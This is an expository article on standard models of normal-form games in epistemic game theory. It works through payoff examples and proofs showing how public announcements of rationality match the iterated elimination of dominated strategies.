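# Standard models of normal-form games: state spaces, strategy functions and the removal of strategies

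## Normal-form games, state spaces and strategy functions

A standard model of a normal-form game represents the game as a set of possible situations, called states, one for each combination of strategies that the players could use. Such models belong to epistemic game theory, which studies how players' knowledge and beliefs affect their choices. A game lists the players, what each can do and what each gets from every outcome. As Bonanno (2015) points out in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, the game itself does not specify what the players choose or what they believe about each other's choices. A model adds these states and specifies the strategy that every player uses in each one. Players can then know, or be uncertain about, which state is the actual one.

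The set-up comes from Battigalli and Bonanno's (1999) survey, *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*. Apt and Zvesper (2010) adopted it in *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* and used "standard" for the model whose states are the strategy combinations.

### Games, best responses and strict dominance

A normal-form game, also called a strategic game, consists of two or more players, with a non-empty set of strategies Hᵢ and a payoff function pᵢ for each player i. A strategy profile, which Apt and Zvesper call a "joint strategy", contains one strategy for each player. The payoff function pᵢ assigns a real number to every profile. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. Apt and Zvesper allow infinite strategy sets, while many other writers use only finite ones.

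Bonanno works with a game in which player 1 picks one of the rows A to D and player 2 picks one of the columns e to h. Player 1 receives these payoffs:

| Player 1 | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **B** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| **D** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Player 2 receives these:

| Player 2 | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
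| **B** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A strategy is a best response to the other players' choices if no alternative gives a higher payoff against those choices. Player 1's best response to e is A, which gives a payoff of 6. The best response to f is B, to g it is C, and to h it is D, so every row is a best response to some column. For player 2, f is a best response to A and to C, e is a best response to B, and f and g are both best responses to D. Column h is not a best response to any row.

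One strategy strictly dominates another when it gives its player a strictly higher payoff whatever the other players do. Column g strictly dominates h because it gives player 2 a higher payoff in every row: 1 against 0, 2 against 1, 1 against 0, and 3 against 1. Column f gives a higher payoff than g in rows A, B and C, but does not strictly dominate g because both give 3 in row D.

These two comparisons depend only on the order of the payoffs, so Bonanno treats the numbers in both tables as rankings. The size of the payoffs matters only when a player weighs the opponents' choices by probability. Apt (2007) also covers that case in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, where a strategy in a finite game may be a best response to a belief that is a probability distribution over the opponents' strategies instead of one definite choice by each opponent.

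### Restrictions

Suppose player 1 can rule out column h. Row C gives player 1 payoffs of 5, 3 and 6 against the three remaining columns, and row D gives 2, 2 and 3, so C strictly dominates D. C does not dominate D in the full game, because D is better against h. Whether one strategy dominates another therefore depends on which strategies the opponents might still play, so the definition of dominance needs a way to refer to part of a game.

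A restriction of a game H is a list G = (G₁, …, Gₙ) in which each Gᵢ is a subset of player i's original strategy set Hᵢ, with the payoffs unchanged. A restriction G lies inside a restriction G′ when Gᵢ ⊆ G′ᵢ for every player i. In Bonanno's game, ({A, B}, {e, f}) lies inside ({A, B, C}, {e, f}), and every restriction lies inside the full game. Some restrictions are not comparable. For example, neither ({A}, {e, f}) nor ({A, B}, {e}) contains the other, because the first has fewer rows but more columns.

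With this notion the definition of strict dominance becomes exact. Write s₋ᵢ for a choice of strategies by everyone except player i, and G₋ᵢ for the set of all such choices available in G. Then a strategy tᵢ strictly dominates sᵢ on G if

pᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every s₋ᵢ in G₋ᵢ.

This condition involves only the opponents' part of G. Apt and Zvesper let both tᵢ and sᵢ come from the original set Hᵢ, whether or not they are still in Gᵢ. So C strictly dominates D on the restriction ({D}, {e, f, g}), even though C has been removed. Best responses, however, are defined by comparison with only the strategies still in the restriction. A strategy sᵢ is a best response in a restriction G′ to s₋ᵢ if pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every tᵢ in G′ᵢ. A strategy can therefore become a best response simply because a better one has been removed.

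### States and strategy functions

Battigalli and Bonanno treat a state as a complete description of the world. For a game, the first part of that description that matters is what each player plays. An event is any set of states, and it represents a proposition. For example, the event that player 1 plays A is the set of all states in which player 1 plays A. The intersection of two events corresponds to "and", and their union corresponds to "or".

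A strategy function σᵢ assigns to each state ω the strategy σᵢ(ω) that player i uses there. A model for a restriction G is a set of states Ω together with one strategy function per player, each taking its values in that player's set Gᵢ. Apt and Zvesper use "model" for only these components and add the players' information separately. Many other writers, such as Battigalli and Bonanno, include beliefs or knowledge in the model itself.

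Bonanno's model of the game above has five states.

| State | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's strategy** | B | A | A | D | D |
| **Player 2's strategy** | e | e | g | g | h |

The game has sixteen profiles, and this model contains five of them. Strategies C and f occur in no state. A model can leave out strategies because it represents one context in which people might play the game, and in this context nobody plays C or f. A model may also have two or more states with the same profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) allows both omission and repetition, saying that the function from states to profiles "need not be one–one or even onto". Two states with the same profile can differ in what the players know, so repetition can be useful when a model describes knowledge as well as strategies.

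In the standard model for G, the states are exactly the profiles of G, each occurring once, and σᵢ maps each profile to its i-th entry (a projection). Apt's earlier paper has this construction without the name. There he assumes a general set of states, with at least as many states as any one player has strategies, and mentions the set of profiles only as "a natural example" of one. Apt and Zvesper's general definition has no such minimum size, so a single state in which player 1 uses A and player 2 uses e counts as a model of Bonanno's game.

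Some authors build the special case into their general definition, which can obscure the difference between a model and a standard model. In *Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games*, van Benthem (2007) takes the worlds of a game model to be strategy profiles, and on what he calls a minimalist view, he reads the game matrix directly as a model of the players' knowledge. His "general game models" are what remains when some profiles are removed, so they can omit a profile but not repeat one. He acknowledges this choice and notes that richer models exist, but a reader who first meets the word "model" there could easily conclude that a state is just a cell of the matrix.

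### The standard model of a two-by-two game

Suppose player 1 has the strategies U (up) and D (down), and player 2 has the strategies L (left) and R (right). The standard model has four states.

| State ω | σ₁(ω) | σ₂(ω) |
|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | U | L |
| (U, R) | U | R |
| (D, L) | D | L |
| (D, R) | D | R |

The table contains no payoffs, and the model would be the same whatever they were. Leaving them out is harmless because the original game stays fixed, so anyone who needs the payoff at (U, R) can look it up there.

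The model is no longer standard if we add a fifth state in which the players again use U and L, because that profile then occurs twice. If we instead remove both states with D, the remaining two, (U, L) and (U, R), form the standard model of the restriction ({U}, {L, R}) but not of the whole game, since being standard is relative to a restriction. If we remove only (D, R), the remaining three states are not the standard model of any restriction. Both strategies of each player still occur, so a standard model would have to contain all four combinations.

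### From events to restrictions

The last example points to a general question, which is how sets of states relate to sets of strategies. Every event E in a model determines a restriction. For each player, collect the strategies that the player uses somewhere in E:

G_E = (σ₁(E), …, σₙ(E)),

where σᵢ(E) is the set of values that σᵢ takes on E. In the two-by-two standard model the event {(U, L), (U, R)} gives ({U}, {L, R}), and the event {(U, L)} gives ({U}, {L}). Apt and Zvesper also allow a separate event for each player, in which case player i's strategies come from that player's own event Eᵢ. Taking {(U, L), (U, R)} for player 1 and {(U, L), (D, L)} for player 2 gives ({U}, {L}) again.

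Each player uses both of their strategies across the states in the event E = {(U, L), (D, R)}, so G_E is the whole game. In E, player 1 plays U exactly when player 2 plays L. A restriction cannot represent this kind of dependence, because it lists each player's strategies separately and allows every combination of them.

The restriction G_E has exactly the profiles in the event E only when E is rectangular. An event in a standard model is rectangular if it consists of all combinations of strategies from some subset for each player. In a two-player matrix, these are all the cells where a chosen set of rows crosses a chosen set of columns. For any other event, G_E is the smallest restriction whose profiles include everything in E, and it always includes some profiles outside E.

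The same thing happens outside standard models. In Bonanno's five-state model, the event {w₁, w₂, w₃} gives the restriction ({A, B}, {e, g}), which includes the profile (B, g) even though that profile occurs in no state of the model. Even the event of all five states gives only ({A, B, D}, {e, g, h}), because C and f never occur. In the standard model of a game, by contrast, the set of all states always gives the whole game.

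In the two-by-two case, {U, D} and {L, R} each have four subsets, so there are sixteen restrictions. The four states have sixteen subsets, so there are also sixteen events, but restrictions and events do not all match one-to-one. The nine restrictions that leave each player at least one strategy correspond one-to-one to the nine non-empty rectangular events. The six non-rectangular events are the two diagonals of the matrix and the four events with three states, and each yields the whole game.

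In the remaining seven restrictions, some player has no strategy left. Apt and Zvesper explicitly allow these in a companion paper, *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (2010). A profile needs a strategy from every player, so the restriction ({U}, ∅) has no profiles and its standard model has no states. The same is true of the other six, so all seven share the empty model. Converting that model back into a restriction gives (∅, ∅), which loses the information that player 1 still had U in ({U}, ∅).

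Apart from this exception, a standard model carries the same information as its restriction, since the restriction determines the model and the strategies used in the model make up the restriction. For finite games the exception hardly matters if the players discard only strictly dominated strategies. In a chain of strategies where each strictly dominates the one before, the payoff against any fixed choice by the opponents rises at every step, so no strategy can repeat. With finitely many strategies, the chain must therefore end at one that no strategy strictly dominates, and the players keep it. If the strategy set is infinite, the chain may never end, and every strategy may be strictly dominated.

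### Knowledge on the same four states

So far, the states specify the players' strategies but not their information. A possibility correspondence Pᵢ represents player i's information. It is a function that assigns to each state ω the set Pᵢ(ω) of states that the player considers possible when ω is the actual state. Player i knows an event E at ω if Pᵢ(ω) ⊆ E, meaning that E contains every state the player considers possible at ω.

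For this to deserve the name of knowledge, Apt and Zvesper impose three conditions.

- Pᵢ(ω) is never empty.
- If ω′ is in Pᵢ(ω), then Pᵢ(ω′) = Pᵢ(ω).
- The actual state ω is always in Pᵢ(ω).

Under these conditions the sets Pᵢ(ω) partition the states into cells that do not overlap. The player can tell which cell contains the actual state but cannot tell apart the states within it. Robert Aumann introduced such partitions into game theory. If the actual state may lie outside Pᵢ(ω) while the other two conditions hold, the sets describe beliefs, which can be false. For example, if player 2 considers only (U, L) possible at every state, then at (D, L) player 2 mistakenly believes that player 1 plays U.

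Let player 1's cells in the four-state, two-by-two model be {(U, L), (U, R)} and {(D, L), (D, R)}. Player 1 then knows their own strategy but nothing about player 2's. In what van Benthem calls the full model, every player has this kind of knowledge. The event "player 2 plays L" is {(U, L), (D, L)}. It contains neither cell, so player 1 does not know it in any state. The event "player 1 plays U or player 2 plays L" is {(U, L), (U, R), (D, L)}. Player 1 knows this event at (U, L) and (U, R) because it contains the whole cell made up of those two states. At (D, L) the event is true, but player 1 does not know it because (D, R) is still possible.

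The definition of a standard model does not require this partition. Four states admit fifteen partitions, so two players can have any of 225 pairs of partitions on the same standard model. If player 1 has a single cell containing all four states, player 1 does not know even their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates that case with the stage before anyone has decided, and excludes it for the stage at which each player has made a choice but has not yet seen the others'. Four of the fifteen partitions give player 1 knowledge of their own strategy. Bonanno makes this knowledge part of the definition of a model. Battigalli and Bonanno treat a player's certainty about their own choice as part of being rational, so their models can contain states where a player lacks that certainty.

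Apt and Zvesper do not require players to know their own strategies either, and they use this freedom to prove a theorem in *The Role of Monotonicity*. They take a standard model and a rectangular event F, and give every player the same two cells, F and its complement. If F is {(U, L)} in the two-by-two game, then at (U, L) both players know the entire profile. At (U, R), player 1 uses U but considers (D, L) possible. This is odd for someone who has just chosen U, but it does not affect the proof, which concerns only the states in F.

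Whether players know their own strategies also affects how much of their knowledge a restriction can capture. Apt applies the map from events to restrictions to Pᵢ(ω) and takes the result to represent what player i knows about everyone's strategies. Suppose player 1's cells are {(U, L), (D, R)} and {(U, R), (D, L)}. At (U, L), player 1 knows that the profile is (U, L) or (D, R), but the restriction obtained from that cell is the whole game, so it doesn't capture this knowledge. In a two-player standard model, the restriction loses nothing if the player knows their own strategy, because each cell then combines one strategy of that player with a set of the opponent's strategies, and the restriction allows exactly the profiles in the cell. With three players, knowledge can be lost even when players know their own strategies. Player 1 may also know that players 2 and 3 will make matching choices,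 without knowing which, and a restriction can't record the match because it lists each player's strategies separately.

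## A two-state model in which announcements fail to match strategy removal

Players can reason about a game by removing strategies, such as h and then D in Bonanno's game. Each step leaves a smaller restriction. Apt and Zvesper look for a parallel process on models that removes states instead, so that the states left after each round form a model of the restriction left after that round. The two processes match in this way on standard models but not on some others, including one with only two states.

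### Announcements that leave no states

J. A. Plaza introduced public announcements into epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in 1989. As van Benthem defines it, a truthful public announcement of a proposition removes every state in which the proposition is false. In Apt and Zvesper's version, all players make announcements at the same time, and each player i announces an event Eᵢ, which can be any set of states. The announcements E = (E₁, …, Eₙ) reduce a model to the states in the intersection E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ and restrict its strategy functions to those states.

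The same events also determine the restriction G_E = (σ₁(E₁), …, σₙ(Eₙ)). Ideally, the effect of E on a model of G would be a model of G_E.

In Apt and Zvesper's counterexample, player 1 has the strategies U and D, player 2 has the strategies L and R, and the model has only two states.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | (U, L) | no state |
| **D** | no state | (D, R) |

Player 1 announces {(U, L)} and player 2 announces {(D, R)}. The two events have no state in common, so no state survives. But player 1 uses U in the first event and player 2 uses R in the second, so G_E is ({U}, {R}). This restriction contains the profile (U, R), so a model of it needs at least one state.

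The mismatch arises because the model has no state for (U, R). Player 1's event contains every state in which player 1 plays U, so the announcement amounts to "I play U". Player 2's announcement likewise amounts to "I play R". Each player speaks only about their own choice, but U occurs only with L in this model, so "I play U" also rules out R.

We can add payoffs to the example that give the players a reason for these announcements. Let player 1 receive 1 from U and 0 from D, and player 2 receive 1 from R and 0 from L, whatever the other player does. Then U strictly dominates D, R strictly dominates L, and one round of removing dominated strategies leaves ({U}, {R}). But if both players announce that they are not playing a dominated strategy, the two-state model loses both its states. Van Benthem calls a statement self-refuting in a model if announcing it repeatedly eventually leaves no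 states. "Nobody plays a dominated strategy" is self-refuting here, even though each player has a strictly dominant strategy.

The two players' announcements cannot both be true. At (U, L), for example, player 2's announcement is false, whereas Apt and Zvesper describe the announcements as true statements. If every announcement had to be true in the actual state, that state would always survive, but the announcements could still fail to match the removal of strategies. This happens in a model with the three states (U, L), (U, R) and (D, L), where (D, L) is the actual one. Player 1 truthfully announces "I play D", and player 2 announces the set of all states, which conveys no information. Only (D, L) remains. In the game, removing U and none of player 2's strategies leaves the restriction ({D}, {L, R}). In the model, however, R no longer occurs, because player 1's announcement removed (U,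 R), the only state in which player 2 plays R.

Van Benthem reads a missing profile as a constraint that the players commonly know. On that reading, the players in the two-state model know that U goes with L and D goes with R. Their announcements therefore contradict each other, and the empty model is the correct result. The restriction ({U}, {R}) is wrong because it allows (U, R). The two-state model may thus describe some situation well, but it is unsuitable for Apt and Zvesper's purpose. Crossing out strategies leaves the players free to combine the remaining ones in any way, whereas this model excludes some combinations.

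### Proper public announcements

Adding the two missing states does not solve the problem by itself. If the players announce the same two events in the four-state standard model, the intersection is still empty and G_E is still ({U}, {R}). The event {(U, L)} is now a statement about both players' choices and is no longer equivalent to "I play U", because player 1 also plays U at (U, R).

Apt and Zvesper therefore also limit what a player can announce. A proper public announcement by player i in the standard model for G is an event of the form

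G₁ × … × Gᵢ₋₁ × G′ᵢ × Gᵢ₊₁ × … × Gₙ,

where G′ᵢ is a subset of Gᵢ. Player i promises to use a strategy from G′ᵢ and leaves everyone else's choices open. In the two-by-two standard model each player has only four proper announcements, one for each subset of their two strategies. "I play U" is now the row {(U, L), (U, R)}, and "I play R" is the column {(U, R), (D, R)}. They meet in (U, R), which is the only state in the standard model of ({U}, {R}).

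The announcements need not be spoken aloud. Apt and Zvesper's players follow a fixed protocol, so they cannot bluff. Van Benthem imagines a "virtual conversation" in each player's head. Zvesper (2010), in *Playing with Information*, prefers to speak of "private but common" reasoning, in which each player works through the eliminations alone and supposes that the others are doing the same.

### Optimality and the elimination operator

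Apt and Zvesper assume only that each player i gives up strategies according to an optimality property φᵢ(sᵢ, G), a test that a strategy sᵢ either passes or fails in a restriction G. For example, the test may require that no strategy strictly dominates sᵢ on G, or that sᵢ is a best response to some choice by the opponents in G. A test may compare sᵢ only with the strategies still in G (a local property) or with all those in the original game (a global property). Players may use different tests.

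The elimination operator T applies all the tests at once. It turns G into T(G) = (G′₁, …, G′ₙ), where

G′ᵢ = {sᵢ ∈ Gᵢ : φᵢ(sᵢ, G) holds}.

The outcome is the restriction reached by starting from the full game H and applying T repeatedly until nothing changes. In a finite game the process must stop, because each round that changes anything removes at least one strategy. Infinite games can require infinitely many rounds.

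On the side of the model, player i announces the event

Oᵢ = {ω ∈ Ω : φᵢ(σᵢ(ω), G) holds},

which contains the states where player i's strategy passes the test. In a standard model Oᵢ is a proper announcement, because only player i's own entry in the profile decides whether a state belongs to it. This would not be guaranteed if the test also depended on what the player knows at ω.

In Bonanno's game, suppose that both players test for strict dominance.

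| Round | Strategy given up | Restriction left | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | none | ({A, B, C, D}, {e, f, g, h}) | 16 |
| **1** | h | ({A, B, C, D}, {e, f, g}) | 12 |
| **2** | D | ({A, B, C}, {e, f, g}) | 9 |
| **3** | g | ({A, B, C}, {e, f}) | 6 |
| **4** | C | ({A, B}, {e, f}) | 4 |

The first two rounds remove h and D for the reasons already given. Removing row D eliminates the tie between f and g, so f now strictly dominates g, and the third round removes g. Against e and f, A gives player 1 payoffs of 6 and 4 while C gives 5 and 3, so the fourth round removes C. The fifth round removes nothing, because each remaining strategy is the best response to one of the opponent's remaining strategies.

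The players make the same announcement in every round, "I am not playing a strictly dominated strategy", but it refers to a smaller restriction each time, so repeating it can remove more states.

### Why the two processes agree on standard models

Apt and Zvesper prove that repeated announcements of optimality, starting from the standard model for H, end in the standard model for the outcome. They first treat proper announcements in general, then announcements of optimality, and finally repetition. For a single round, suppose that every player still has at least one strategy in G.

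**Proper announcements.** Let each player i announce the event Eᵢ that keeps the strategies in G′ᵢ. A profile s belongs to Eᵢ exactly when its i-th entry sᵢ is in G′ᵢ. It therefore belongs to all the events exactly when every sᵢ is in the corresponding G′ᵢ, which gives

E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ = G′₁ × … × G′ₙ.

This step uses the fact that the state space of a standard model is the product of the strategy sets. Every combination of the remaining strategies was a state initially, so it is still a state after the announcements.

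We still have to check that G_E is (G′₁, …, G′ₙ). Player i uses only strategies from G′ᵢ in Eᵢ. Conversely, each strategy in G′ᵢ occurs in Eᵢ, because one can combine it with any choices by the other players. So σᵢ(Eᵢ) = G′ᵢ, and the surviving states form the standard model for G_E.

**Announcements of optimality.** T(G) is the restriction determined by the events O₁, …, Oₙ. If a strategy sᵢ passes player i's test in G, then some state ω has σᵢ(ω) = sᵢ, because the projection σᵢ takes every value in Gᵢ. That state is in Oᵢ, so sᵢ is in σᵢ(Oᵢ). Conversely, player i uses each strategy in σᵢ(Oᵢ) in some state of Oᵢ, so that strategy passes the test by the definition of Oᵢ.

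This argument works without the product because it never combines the strategies of different players. It works even in the two-state model, where both strategy functions are onto. With the payoffs above, O₁ is {(U, L)} and O₂ is {(D, R)}, and these determine the restriction ({U}, {R}), as T does. The failure comes only from intersecting the two events.

Bonanno's five-state model has a different defect. It leaves out C and f, so its strategy functions are not onto. After one round of elimination in the full game, T keeps A, B, C and D for player 1 and e, f and g for player 2, but the events O₁ and O₂ in the five-state model give only ({A, B, D}, {e, g}).

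Apt and Zvesper derive the theorem from these two results in a single line. Suppose that after k rounds the players have reached the standard model for Tᵏ, the restriction obtained by applying T to H k times. Their announcements of optimality are proper, so the next model is the standard model for the restriction these announcements determine, which is T(Tᵏ) = Tᵏ⁺¹. The players start with the standard model for T⁰ = H, so by induction they reach the standard model for Tᵏ after k rounds, for every k. Once applying T no longer changes the restriction, the announcements remove nothing more.

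The assumption that every player has a strategy left matters only for the intermediate results. If player 1 has none, the model is empty, and we can no longer tell from it which strategies player 2 has left. The theorem still holds if we allow the empty model. Player 1 never gets a strategy back, so the outcome has no profiles and its standard model is empty too.

The proof does not depend on what the tests are. Apt and Zvesper (2018), in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, point out that the result holds for arbitrary properties, including non-monotonic ones, which a strategy can satisfy in a restriction but fail in a larger one. The result would hold even for a test that kept only the alphabetically first strategy. The theorem guarantees that removing states matches removing strategies, but it gives no reason to think that a particular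 test is sensible for a rational player.

### Which other models would work

Apt and Zvesper propose standard models to avoid the mismatch in the two-state example, but they claim only to "partially motivate" van Benthem's use of these models. One can easily check that some other models also avoid it.

Take any model of G in which every profile occurs in at least one state, and define a proper announcement by player i as the set of all states in which player i uses a strategy from G′ᵢ. A state remains after everyone's announcements exactly when its profile belongs to G′₁ × … × G′ₙ. All states with these profiles remain, so the result is a model of the smaller restriction in which every profile occurs. The strategy functions are onto, so the argument about optimality still applies without change, and one can repeat the announcements as before until they produce a model of the outcome in which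 every profile occurs.

For instance, if we add a second copy of (U, R) to the two-by-two standard model and keep the payoffs that make U and R dominant, announcing optimality leaves the two copies of (U, R). The resulting model is not standard, but it contains exactly the strategies that survive elimination.

Zvesper calls a model "full" if every profile occurs in it, which is a broader use of the word than van Benthem's. Zvesper expects a model of a particular game to be full, and notes that the thesis's results about common belief in rationality would still hold if the states were simply the profiles. The thesis allows more general state spaces mainly to avoid "the potential charge of over-simplification".

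A model that has no state for some profile can still give the right result for a particular game. If U and R are dominant, a model with the states (U, L), (U, R) and (D, R) does so, since announcing optimality leaves (U, R). But any such model gives the wrong result for some payoffs. Suppose that a profile s has no state, and give each player a payoff of 1 for using their own strategy in s and 0 for any other. One round of eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves only s, while the corresponding announcements leave no states. Apt and Zvesper's example is the case where s is (U, R). So a model works for all payoffs only if every profile occurs in it, and the check above shows that this condition is also sufficient.

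The standard model is the smallest model of this kind, since removing any of its states would leave out a profile. It is therefore the simplest sufficient choice, but it is not necessary.

Repeated states do require care in defining announcements. Zvesper gives two versions of the definition of an "individual" announcement for models in general, as if they were equivalent. In the first, the event consists of exactly the states in which player i uses one of certain strategies. In the second, the profiles that occur in the event are all the combinations of those strategies with the other players' choices. The two versions agree in a standard model, but they can differ when states repeat. Suppose the two-by-two model has two copies of (U, L). Player 1 announces every state except the first copy, and player 2 announces every state except the second. All four profiles still occur in each event,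 so both announcements satisfy the second version, and neither player has given up a strategy. Yet together they have removed (U, L). If the players now announce U and L, no state remains, just as in the two-state example. The first version prevents this, because a player who keeps U must keep every state in which they play U.

Zvesper also suggests a stricter requirement, that the model left after an announcement should be the one people would have started with for the smaller game. Standard models satisfy this requirement. A rule that gives every profile exactly two states would also satisfy it, since proper announcements would keep or remove both copies together. The requirement rules out uneven repetition, but the reason for using one state per profile instead of two is still simplicity.

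## A three-by-three game solved by repeated announcements

An announcement of optimality compares a player's strategy with everything left in the game and ignores what that player knows. Van Benthem's announcements are about players who have some information and judge their own strategy by it. His main example is a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. Player 1 receives these payoffs:

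| Player 1 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **e** | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **f** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Player 2 receives these:

| Player 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **e** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **f** | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Column a strictly dominates c, because a gives player 2 payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 against the three rows, while c gives 1, 0 and 0. At first this is the only strict dominance in the game. Row d gives player 1 a higher payoff than f against a and b, but against c, f gives 2 and d gives 1. Once c is removed, d strictly dominates f.

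Player 2 had a reason to keep b only because it gives a payoff of 4 against f. Against d and e, a gives 3 and 2 while b gives 2 and 0, so b is removed next. Then e is removed, because it does better than d only against b. This leaves (d, a), the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

### What the players know

In van Benthem's full model of this game, the states are the nine strategy profiles. A player can tell two profiles apart exactly when their own strategy differs between them. Player 1's cells are therefore the three rows and player 2's cells are the three columns, so at (f, a) player 1 considers (f, a), (f, b) and (f, c) possible.

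Apt and Zvesper start from models in general. They call a player's possibility correspondence standard if

Pᵢ(ω) = {ω′ ∈ Ω : σᵢ(ω′) = σᵢ(ω)},

so that the player considers possible all the states in which they use the strategy they are actually using. The standard knowledge model for a restriction G is the standard model for G with these correspondences. In a standard model σᵢ reads off the i-th entry of a profile, and the formula becomes van Benthem's condition that two profiles agree in the i-th entry. The full model of a finite game is therefore the same thing as its standard knowledge model. Apt and Zvesper's definition also covers infinite strategy sets.

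Such a model describes what game theorists call the *ex interim* stage, when players know only their own choices. Van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy (2010) read the game matrix the same way in *Toward a Theory of Play*.

An announcement now changes the players' knowledge as well as the set of states. Apt and Zvesper intersect each Pᵢ(ω) with the states that survive. If the actual state is (d, a), the four eliminations have these effects:

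| Round | Strategy removed | States left | What player 1 thinks player 2 may play | What player 2 thinks player 1 may play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | none | 9 | a, b, c | d, e, f |
| **1** | c | 6 | a, b | d, e, f |
| **2** | f | 4 | a, b | d, e |
| **3** | b | 2 | a | d, e |
| **4** | e | 1 | a | d |

In each round, only one player learns something about the other's choice. Player 2 already knew that player 2 was not playing c, so the first round informs only player 1.

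### Rationality at a state

Apt and Zvesper apply the optimality property to a smaller restriction in order to judge a strategy by what its player knows. Player i is rational at ω if φᵢ(σᵢ(ω), G_P) holds, where P is Pᵢ(ω) and G_P is the restriction that P determines. They describe G_P as the game the player knows to be relevant to the choice.

In a standard knowledge model G_P has a simple form. Player i uses the same strategy ωᵢ throughout the cell, and every combination of the opponents' remaining strategies occurs in it. So

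G_P = (G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, {ωᵢ}, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ).

At (f, a) in the nine-state model, player 1's restriction is ({f}, {a, b, c}) and player 2's is ({d, e, f}, {a}). An announcement of optimality would instead test f and a in the whole game. The two tests include the same strategies for the opponent and differ only in which of the player's own strategies remain.

### Local and global tests

That difference can change the result of a local test, which checks for better strategies only in Gᵢ rather than in the original set Hᵢ.

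Suppose that c has been removed and that the actual state is (f, a). Player 1 considers (f, a) and (f, b) possible, which gives the restriction ({f}, {a, b}). Strategy f gives player 1 a payoff of 0 against a and 1 against b. Player 1 is rational on the local test, because f is player 1's only strategy in this restriction. The global test also compares f with d, which gives 2 against both columns, so player 1 is not rational on that test. The global test surely gives the right answer, because a player who knows they have chosen f can still ask whether d would have been better.

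If the players used the local test, c would not have been removed. At (d, c), for instance, player 2's restriction is ({d, e, f}, {c}), so the test compares c only with itself, and no strategy strictly dominates itself. The same holds for both players at all nine states, so the announcement "I am rational" is true everywhere and removes nothing, however often the players repeat it. Apt and Zvesper point out that the local versions of best response and weak dominance fail for the same reason.

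Local tests cause no such problem for announcements of optimality, because the restriction still contains the player's alternatives. These announcements compare f with d as long as d is still in the game, and they reduce the model from nine states to one in the four rounds above. A local test becomes empty only when applied to players who know their own strategy.

### Why global tests give the right result

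Apt and Zvesper isolate the feature of global tests that matters. A property φᵢ has it if the verdict on a strategy does not depend on which of the player's own strategies remain. For all Gᵢ and G′ᵢ that contain sᵢ, and all G₋ᵢ,

φᵢ(sᵢ, (Gᵢ, G₋ᵢ)) holds if and only if φᵢ(sᵢ, (G′ᵢ, G₋ᵢ)) holds.

Global strict dominance satisfies this condition because its definition refers to Hᵢ and G₋ᵢ but not to Gᵢ. Local strict dominance violates it. Against {a, b}, strategy f is not strictly dominated when it is player 1's only strategy, but d strictly dominates it when player 1 has both.

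They prove that if every player's property satisfies the condition, then repeated announcements of rationality that start from the standard knowledge model for the original game H end in the standard knowledge model for the outcome of the elimination process.

To prove this, let G be any restriction and ω any state in its standard knowledge model. The optimality test evaluates ωᵢ in (Gᵢ, G₋ᵢ), and the rationality test evaluates it in ({ωᵢ}, G₋ᵢ). Both restrictions contain ωᵢ and have the same opponents' part, so by the condition the two tests give the same result. Player i is therefore rational in exactly the states where their strategy is optimal, so the two announcements are the same event. By the theorem on announcements of optimality, the surviving states form the standard model for T(G), the restriction left after one round of elimination.

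The next round of the argument also requires a standard knowledge model. After the announcement, player i considers possible the states in the old cell that survive. These are exactly the surviving states with the same i-th entry, so the new possibility correspondence is standard. The players now have the standard knowledge model for T(G), and the argument repeats.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the condition. It also relies on the players having no private information about each other's choices. If player 1 had some about player 2's choice, G_P would contain fewer of player 2's strategies than G does, and the two tests could disagree even for a global property.

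### Weak and strong rationality

Van Benthem arrived at his version of the theorem by asking what the players could truthfully say to each other. He normally lets them say only things they know, which rules out the most obvious announcement, "I am playing a best response". The next table shows which players' strategies are best responses at each state of the original game.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
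| **d** | both | neither | neither |
| **e** | player 2 | player 1 | neither |
| **f** | neither | player 2 | player 1 |

Player 2 plays a best response in three of the nine states. But no column consists entirely of such states, so at the start there is no state in which player 2 knows that they are playing a best response. The same is true of player 1 and the rows. Even at the equilibrium (d, a), neither player initially knows that their strategy is a best response.

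Van Benthem defines two weaker conditions that a player can know to hold. Player i is weakly rational at a state if, for each alternative strategy, player i considers some state possible in which the current strategy does at least as well as that alternative. Player i is strongly rational if player i considers some single state possible in which the current strategy does at least as well as every alternative. Van Benthem says that weakly rational players "are no fools", while strongly rational players can hope that they are being clever. Both conditions depend only on the player's cell, so a player who satisfies either one knows it.

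Strong rationality implies weak rationality, since the one state that strong rationality requires works for every alternative. The converse fails because weak rationality allows a different state for each alternative.

In the full model of a finite game, weak rationality fails exactly on the strictly dominated rows and columns. Repeatedly announcing weak rationality therefore carries out the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Repeatedly announcing strong rationality removes every strategy that is not a best response to any of the opponent's remaining choices. This is a form of rationalizability, introduced by the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, that considers only definite choices by the opponent, not probabilities.

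In van Benthem's example, the two announcements remove the same states in every round. Column c contains no state in which player 2 plays a best response, so announcing strong rationality removes c. This eliminates the only state in which f was a best response, so the next announcement removes row f. Later announcements remove b and e in the same way.

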